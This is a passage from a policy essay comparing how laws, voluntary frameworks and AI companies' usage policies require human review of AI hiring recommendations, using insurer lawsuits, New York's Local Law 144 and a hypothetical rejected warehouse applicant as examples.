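Article 14 is mainly the vendor's responsibility, so nothing the employer does with its staff can fully satisfy it. A vendor that followed the Playbook would help by making the output interpretable and testing the system with the people who will use it. NIST's framework also includes override mechanisms in its plans for monitoring systems, but it doesn't specify that a recruiter should be able to reverse a recommendation or stop the software safely from her own screen, so the employer needs to check for both before buying.

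Singapore's method has a different gap, because an employer could follow it and still breach the GDPR. The Spanish branch could put a person over the loop without necessarily breaching Article 14 of the AI Act. But the 4,050 rejections that no one read would probably count as solely automated decisions under the GDPR, so the employer would need one of the GDPR's exceptions.

NIST's voluntary framework and Singapore's 2026 framework both call for organisations to check whether oversight works, which Article 26 of the Act leaves implicit. A European employer could run similar checks and use the results as evidence that the people overseeing its systems are competent.

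### How many organisations use them

There is little good evidence on how widely organisations use these frameworks. The OECD's entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary, and organisations can use it without telling NIST. The AI Governance Handbook lists Anthropic, UiPath and Changi Airport among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. These examples, like Oregon's rules, show that some organisations use the frameworks, but not what share do.

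Even less is known about whether adoption changes practice. A count of certificates wouldn't show how many wrong decisions people catch. Comparing certified companies with others would also be misleading, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate.

An employer can test whether adopting a framework helps its recruiters catch errors. It could plant 100 errors for them to find before adopting the framework and 100 comparable ones a few months later. If they caught 60 the first time and 70 the second, the improvement could easily be chance, while a rise to 75 probably wouldn't be. Even then, the recruiters might have done better because the vendor had improved its screen in the meantime. A company with many hiring offices could avoid this problem by introducing the framework in a random half of them first and testing the recruiters in both halves.

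## How company oversight policies work in practice

Companies also write their own oversight rules. Some govern how engineers build the company's products, some govern how customers may use those products, and others are promises to a government or the public. For example, an employer whose ranking software runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic has to follow that developer's usage policy, even in a country with no AI law.

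### Rules for a company's own products

Microsoft's product teams must follow its Responsible AI Standard. The oversight goal in the public edition (Microsoft, 2022) is that "Microsoft AI systems include capabilities that support informed human oversight and control". A team has to name the people who will oversee the system, then design the screens, alerts and training material those people need to do the job and stay aware of automation bias. Before release, the team tests whether overseers can do each of their tasks "in realistic conditions", using criteria set in advance.

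This is more explicit than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight but doesn't tell providers to test it with people. However, a team that doesn't meet its own criteria only has to agree with its internal reviewers on a plan for managing the gap. The oversight goal doesn't require the team to hold back the product until it has closed the gap.

Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new version separates the company's duties as a developer from its duties when it deploys other companies' AI, which previously had no chapter of their own. On its website, Microsoft still states the principle behind these rules broadly: "People should be accountable for AI systems".

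Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 internal reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features before release. These figures don't show how many products Microsoft changed or stopped as a result, or whether its customers' overseers catch more errors.

Google's AI Principles are much shorter. In the original 2018 version, Google promised that its AI would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control". Since a revision in February 2025, it has committed to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Neither version defines "appropriate". The revision, which Google could make without anyone's permission, also dropped a list of uses the company had promised not to pursue, including weapons.

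### Conditions for customers

Usage policies apply to many more organisations. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and list employment as one of those areas. OpenAI also bars users of its ChatGPT agent from making automated decisions in sensitive domains "without human involvement". Neither rule specifies what the person has to do, so an employer could argue that a recruiter who clicks "confirm all" has reviewed the rejections.

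Another of OpenAI's rules could prohibit some hiring tools altogether. It bars customers from evaluating people based on their "personal traits", which includes profiling. This might prohibit software that infers an applicant's personality from a cover letter. Ranking applicants by their licences and experience is presumably allowed, since otherwise the rule on human review in employment would have little to apply to.

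Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November, is more detailed. It covers the use of AI for "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates". Before the employer acts on a recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to judge the output in that field. The employer must also tell applicants clearly that it used AI.

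For the ranking software, this is stricter than the AI Act, which doesn't generally require a person to review every decision. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but none of the exemptions covers employment. The recruiters would have to spend the full 400 hours a month reviewing all 6,000 recommendations, including the 1,500 to keep an applicant under consideration. An employer that read only a sample of the rejections, or only the files with warning signs, would breach the policy.

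Both companies monitor how customers use their models and can cut off access, though OpenAI lets customers appeal. When an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, the developer normally sees only the CVs and the rankings, because the recruiter reviews them afterwards in the employer's own hiring system. Monitoring therefore works better against someone who asks a model to write malware than against an employer whose recruiters don't open the CVs. Neither policy provides for routine inspections of customers' review records.

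OpenAI can also exempt approved partners from certain restrictions case by case, and Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers. Neither company's policy excludes use in recruitment. This matters in the EU because the European Commission's draft guidelines treat a general-purpose tool as high-risk unless its vendor consistently excludes such uses.

### Public pledges

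In September 2024, more than 100 companies signed the EU's AI Pact, a set of pledges that are not legally binding. Each promised to adopt a governance strategy and "work towards future compliance with the AI Act", to identify systems likely to be high-risk, and to promote AI literacy among its staff. More than half made further pledges, some of them on human oversight.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The original text had no dates, but the companies have since accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must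 have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies must hire the auditors by the end of the year, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord as "police yourselves", which is a little harsh because an external auditor could find problems that a company's own staff overlook or prefer to ignore. But the accord concerns the safety of the models, so an auditor could approve every control at Anthropic or OpenAI without learning whether a recruiter reads the CVs that their models rank.

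Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in the same month. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code could make systems easier to stop, but people would still need to recognize when to intervene.

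| Policy | Who must act | Who checks | What happens on breach | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Standard | Microsoft's own teams | Internal reviewers | Microsoft decides | Microsoft rewrites it |
| Google's principles | Google | Google | Google decides | Google rewrites them |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Customers and users | OpenAI | Loss of access, with an appeal | OpenAI rewrites them (30 days' notice last time) |
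| Anthropic's usage policy | Customers and users | Anthropic | Warning, limits, suspension or termination | Anthropic rewrites it (35 days' notice last time) |
| AI Pact | Companies that sign | Mainly the companies themselves | No legal penalty | Each company chooses its extra pledges |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal teams, external auditors and board committees | No legal penalty | The companies and the White House agree on changes |
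| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft, for its own models | Microsoft | Nothing yet, as it is a draft | Microsoft is revising it |

### Two American health insurers

The best-documented disputes over whether companies really review automated recommendations come from American health insurance, where a review takes a doctor's time and may lead the insurer to pay for treatment.

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to cut off payment, overriding the patients' own doctors, and pressed its staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. If so, this target made it almost impossible for staff to depart from the tool's estimates. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions and describes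 it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit say that 90% of appealed denials are reversed, a figure often cited as the tool's error rate. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those numbers, 20 of every 10,000 patients who are refused payment appeal, and 18 of them win. This doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But because so few patients appeal, appeals are a poor substitute for a proper review of each decision.

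In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The court could examine whether UnitedHealth had followed its own insurance documents, which described decisions by clinical staff and physicians, but the judge did not decide whether it had. Using the company's records, a US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The finding doesn't establish that nH Predict caused the increase.

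In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx checks whether a treatment matches the diagnoses for which Cigna pays automatically, and doctors then signed off the mismatches in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that the check denies nobody care, because it takes place after treatment. Patients could still have to pay for that treatment themselves. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the practice to continue, again without deciding whether the patients' allegations were true.

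A recruiter who spent 1.2 seconds on each of the 4,500 recommended rejections could confirm them all in an hour and a half. Whatever the courts decide about Cigna, its example shows why a rule that "a doctor signs every refusal" or "a recruiter confirms every rejection" is too weak unless it includes a realistic review time.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's law on hiring software shows the risk of imposing duties that few people check. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. It doesn't require human oversight. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

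For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools. The law also covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters have enough say to put the software outside the law, and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt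 employer from one that is ignoring the law.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about the tools. It had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it examined, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Because the department's checks had missed potential violations, its low count was weak evidence that employers were complying.

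Outsiders usually check compliance with a company's own policy even less than compliance with this law. The New York studies are a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that recruiters follow company policies, though they don't prove that employers ignore them.

### How often companies review AI output

Surveys suggest that many companies don't review AI output consistently. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use, and about as many said that employees checked 20% of it or less. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

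These figures include marketing texts and meeting summaries, where skipping a check may do little harm, so they can't show how often recruiters read rejected applicants' CVs. People may also overstate how carefully they work. Still, an employer that writes "a person reviews all AI output" into its policy should expect some staff to break the rule unless it checks that they follow it.

One reason may be that companies rely on each other's assurances. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies used AI in their core business. Ten described having to place blind faith in other companies' compliance, and 11 mentioned too much reliance on good faith and assumptions. Thirteen worried that companies were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. Two mentioned financial pressure on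 auditors to approve what they were checking, which is relevant to the White House accord because each company hires its own auditor. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so their answers illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

Another reason is that companies may not know which AI systems they have. When Sharma, the consultant who assessed about a dozen deployers, asked them to name every AI system they used, people would first list three or four obvious ones, and then the human resources team would mention a screening tool it was trying out. A company can't make sure anyone oversees a tool it hasn't listed, so it has to make an inventory before it writes its oversight policy.

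### When a company goes further than the law

Company policies can also protect people before the law does. In June 2022, Microsoft introduced the second version of its Standard and announced that it would withdraw Azure Face features that claimed to infer people's emotions, gender and age. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using the features. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work took effect more than two and a half years later, in February 2025. In the meantime, new customers couldn't use Microsoft's service to judge whether a job applicant looked enthusiastic, but they could still buy a similar product from another company.

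The policy worked because Microsoft controlled the feature and could switch it off, so it didn't have to rely on thousands of customers to supervise it properly. A developer has much less control over whether recruiters read CVs.

A company can also keep its policy under pressure from a powerful customer. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks such policies. Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person's decision, so the second ban requires human control. Anthropic kept that ban at the risk of losing government business.

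The case has limited relevance to hiring. The AI Act doesn't cover military systems, and refusing to supply a system is different from overseeing one. The policy also binds only Anthropic's customers, so a government that dislikes it can look for another supplier. OpenAI has its own limits on such work. It won't support decisions on the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", though the word "appropriate" leaves more room for negotiation than a ban would.

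### Speed, technical knowledge and reach

Supporters of company policies can point out that companies act faster than legislators. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new controls for models that take physical actions, and the controls took effect five weeks later. The EU took eight months to postpone its high-risk duties, which was quick for an EU law.

A company can weaken a rule as quickly as it can strengthen one. In its 2025 update, Anthropic limited its high-risk requirements to output that reaches consumers, leaving out dealings between businesses. This made it debatable whether the requirements covered a ranking that only recruiters see. The 2026 version clearly covers such a ranking but drops journalism from the high-risk list, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since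 February 2021. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until late 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations. An employer that bases its procedures on a usage policy should therefore have someone read every new version.

Developers also know their technology well, and the new rules for physical actions show the benefit. Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to the model, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose. The AI Act requires a stop in a safe state but doesn't mention a lost connection, so Anthropic's rule is a practical addition for equipment such as an insulin pump that gets its instructions from a remote model.

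A developer may know how its model fails without knowing how recruiters work. It can warn that the model misreads CVs with columns, but the employer, the recruiters or a works council is more likely to know how many files a person can read in a day.

The third advantage is that company policies also apply where the law requires less oversight. A Korean employer that can probably avoid the oversight duty in Korea's AI law must still have a qualified person review each recommendation if its software runs on Anthropic's model. The same applies in Colorado, where the law will require a review only for applicants who ask for one. For many applicants outside Europe, a usage policy may be the strictest written rule on how an employer reviews AI recommendations.

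An employer can avoid a developer's usage policy by switching to an open-weight model, which it downloads and runs on its own computers. The model's licence may restrict how people use it, but its developer can't see a breach or cut off access. A strict usage policy could therefore push the least careful employers towards models that nobody monitors, whereas a law applies to employers whichever model they choose.

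### The charge of humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues argue that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" the way some use green slogans, to make a product look good without disclosing uncomfortable facts about it. They say the phrase can mislead because "loop" has two meanings. In engineering, a control loop sends instructions back to a machine and changes what it does, while in everyday speech someone "in the loop" is only kept informed. A vendor can therefore promise a human in the loop when it only shows someone a list of rejections, and let customers assume that person controls the outcome.

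Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person overseeing an AI system has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, they consider the claim of human oversight likely to be humanwashing. OpenAI's condition of "human review" does badly on this test because it requires neither a particular effect nor evidence of one. Anthropic specifies who must review a recommendation and with what authority, but doesn't ask customers to show that their reviewers catch errors. Microsoft's 2022 Standard does best because it requires teams to test oversight before release, although outsiders have to trust that the teams do so.

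A developer benefits if the review requirement in its usage policy makes its model look safe enough for hiring, so it should be able to show that it sometimes enforces the requirement. It could publish how many customers it investigated for inadequate review and how many it suspended, without naming them. A company could fairly object to measuring error rates at every employer that uses its model, on the grounds that a usage policy is a condition for customers and not an advertisement.

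Even a vague promise can give people something to hold the company to. In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the contract claim survived because of the insurer's own description of who makes its decisions. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive claims. In 2024, it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product was as good as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. An employer that falsely advertises that "a recruiter reads every application" could face a similar complaint. However, this legal risk encourages cautious companies to promise less, and a claim that uses a word like "appropriate" is hard to prove false.

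Critics can cite Ben Green's argument that promising oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. The argument applies more strongly to company policies, which no authority enforces and which may persuade a government that it doesn't need to legislate. New York's law creates a related problem, because an employer can avoid the bias audit by exaggerating how much influence its recruiters have.

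The charge is justified when a company advertises a human reviewer but doesn't give that person the time or authority to disagree, or never checks whether the reviewer does. It is weaker against specific rules that a company tests and enforces. An employer can avoid it by publishing test results. A job applicant would learn more from "Our recruiters caught 60 of 100 planted errors last spring" than from "a human makes every decision", even though the first statement is less reassuring.

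### One applicant under three sets of rules

Suppose it is early 2028 and a Spanish employer uses ranking software that runs on Anthropic's model. The employer has also adopted NIST's voluntary framework. The software misses the warehouse applicant's forklift licence, and a recruiter rejects her by pressing "confirm all" on a page of 50 files.

| | AI Act | NIST's framework | Anthropic's usage policy |
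|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Assign competent overseers with enough training, authority and support | Define roles, test oversight and set a risk tolerance | Have a qualified person meaningfully review each recommendation |
| Evidence | Logs, training records and workloads | The employer's own documents and tests | Mainly the employer's review records |
| Checker | A market surveillance authority | The employer | Anthropic |
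| Sanction | Corrective orders and fines | None | Warning, limits, suspension or termination |
| Remedy for her | A complaint and possibly an explanation, but no new decision | None, unless the employer offers one | None, apart from being told about the AI |

Under the AI Act, she can complain to the authority, which could see from the log that the recruiter dealt with 50 files in a second or two. But by the time it acts, the employer has probably given the warehouse job to someone else. Data protection law gives her the best chance of getting a person to look at her file again.

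Under NIST's framework, a rejected applicant has nobody to complain to. Suppose the employer had set its risk tolerance at 45 missed rejections a month and the recruiters missed 40. The employer's records would show that oversight was working as planned, even if she was one of the 40. The framework helps future applicants if the employer uses the tests to improve its reviews, but it doesn't entitle her to anything.

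The usage policy has the clearest rule, and the employer broke it because nobody meaningfully reviewed the applicant's file. She probably can't report this to Anthropic, because the employer has to tell her that it used AI, but Anthropic doesn't require it to name the developer or the model. If Anthropic found out another way and suspended the employer's access, the software would stop ranking new applicants, but her application would stay rejected.

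The employer could do more for the rejected applicant than any of these rules require. Its rejection letter could include the software's reason, "forklift licence: not found", and promise that a recruiter will read the CV of anyone who replies within a week. If one in ten of the 4,500 rejected applicants replied, a recruiter would need 30 hours a month to read their CVs. The employer would also have to keep the vacancy open for that week so that those who replied could still be considered.
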